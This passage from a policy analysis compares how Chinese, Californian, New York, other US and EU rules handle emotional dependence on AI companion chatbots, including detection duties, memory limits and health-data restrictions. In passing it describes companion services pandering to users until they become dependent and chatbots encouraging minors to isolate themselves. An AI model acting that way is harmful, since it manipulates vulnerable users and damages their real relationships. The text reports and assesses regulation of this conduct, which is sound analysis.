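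| EU AI Act | Being phased in | No duty to detect dependence | Neither directly; restricts some emotion recognition |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | In force | No duty to detect dependence | Neither directly; restricts use of health data |

China's measures apply to services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction. Article 8 bans pandering to users to the point that they become emotionally dependent or addicted and their real relationships suffer. Under Article 10, providers may not make dependence or the replacement of social contact a goal of the service.

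The required response to dependence is weak, however. A provider that finds a user becoming overdependent must display a prominent reminder that the content comes from an AI, which Martin has never doubted. The measures don't define overdependence, and Just Security notes that the safety assessments they require have no separate category for it. The largest fine is 200,000 yuan, or about $30,000, though regulators can also order a service to stop. Caixin Global's *China Proposes Limits on AI Companion Apps to Curb Addiction* (2025) reported that the draft included usage limits. The final text gives adults only the two-hour reminder and makes time limits an optional setting in the mode for minors.

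The Chinese scholars 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, propose that the rules consider users' mental health more directly by making mental state one of the criteria for identifying people who need special protection. This could direct help to those who need it most, but providers would have to infer or collect the health information that makes monitoring objectionable.

California's SB 243 defines a companion chatbot partly by its ability to sustain a relationship across many interactions, but the only danger it requires operators to detect in users is suicide or self-harm. The June 2026 version of SB 1119 would have gone further by requiring companies to notify a linked parent within 12 hours if a child's account showed a substantial risk of harm, including severe psychological harm. The final law requires action only for a credible and imminent threat of suicide or self-harm, and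 lets the company choose between notifying a linked parent and giving the child direct access to a crisis line. Slow harms are still covered before release, because companies must assess a new chatbot's risk of severe psychological harm to children.

SB 1119 also requires memory of past conversations to be off by default for children, but its definition of memory excludes information needed for a child's safety. A company could therefore argue that the law allows it to keep a record of a child's growing dependence.

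New York's first AI companion law is also narrower than the concern behind it. Governor Kathy Hochul warned that young people who turn to AI for friendship may be at risk of "poor social development" (WSHU, 2025), which is a slow harm. But the law's detection duty covers only expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm (New York State Senate, *Prohibitions and requirements*, 2025).

New York's new law bans chatbots from claiming to have feelings or encouraging minors to isolate themselves, among other things. It might also ban some check-ins that could reveal a slowly developing harm. According to El Cronista's *NY bans AI chatbots from pretending to be human with kids*, a chatbot may not ask a minor unprompted emotional questions or bring up health or personal details from past chats. Asking a teenager whether they still feel as lonely as they did in March could break both rules. The restrictions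 also cover anyone the company hasn't confirmed to be an adult, so they could apply to Martin until he proves his age. The policy analyst Justine Gluck warns in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that several banned categories are broad or undefined. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027 according to that report, but six months after signing according to Engadget's *New York governor signs AI chatbot child safety law*.

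Chatbot laws in Oregon and Washington take effect on 1 January 2027. Just Security describes them as focused on acute harms and says they ban some manipulative tactics only when the user is a minor. It finds no American statute that protects adults from chatbots designed to induce dependence.

European law mainly affects what a company may infer and store. Help Net Security explains that the AI Act's rules on emotion recognition cover systems that use biometric data, and ban them in workplaces and schools with some medical and safety exceptions. A classifier that reads only what Martin types would probably fall outside these rules, but one that analysed his voice might not. The GDPR allows companies to process health data only under listed exceptions, such as explicit consent, and a stored label of "probably dependent" could well count as health data. A company might therefore have to act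 on signs of dependence among a companion's users in China, but need users' explicit consent to record the same signs in Europe.
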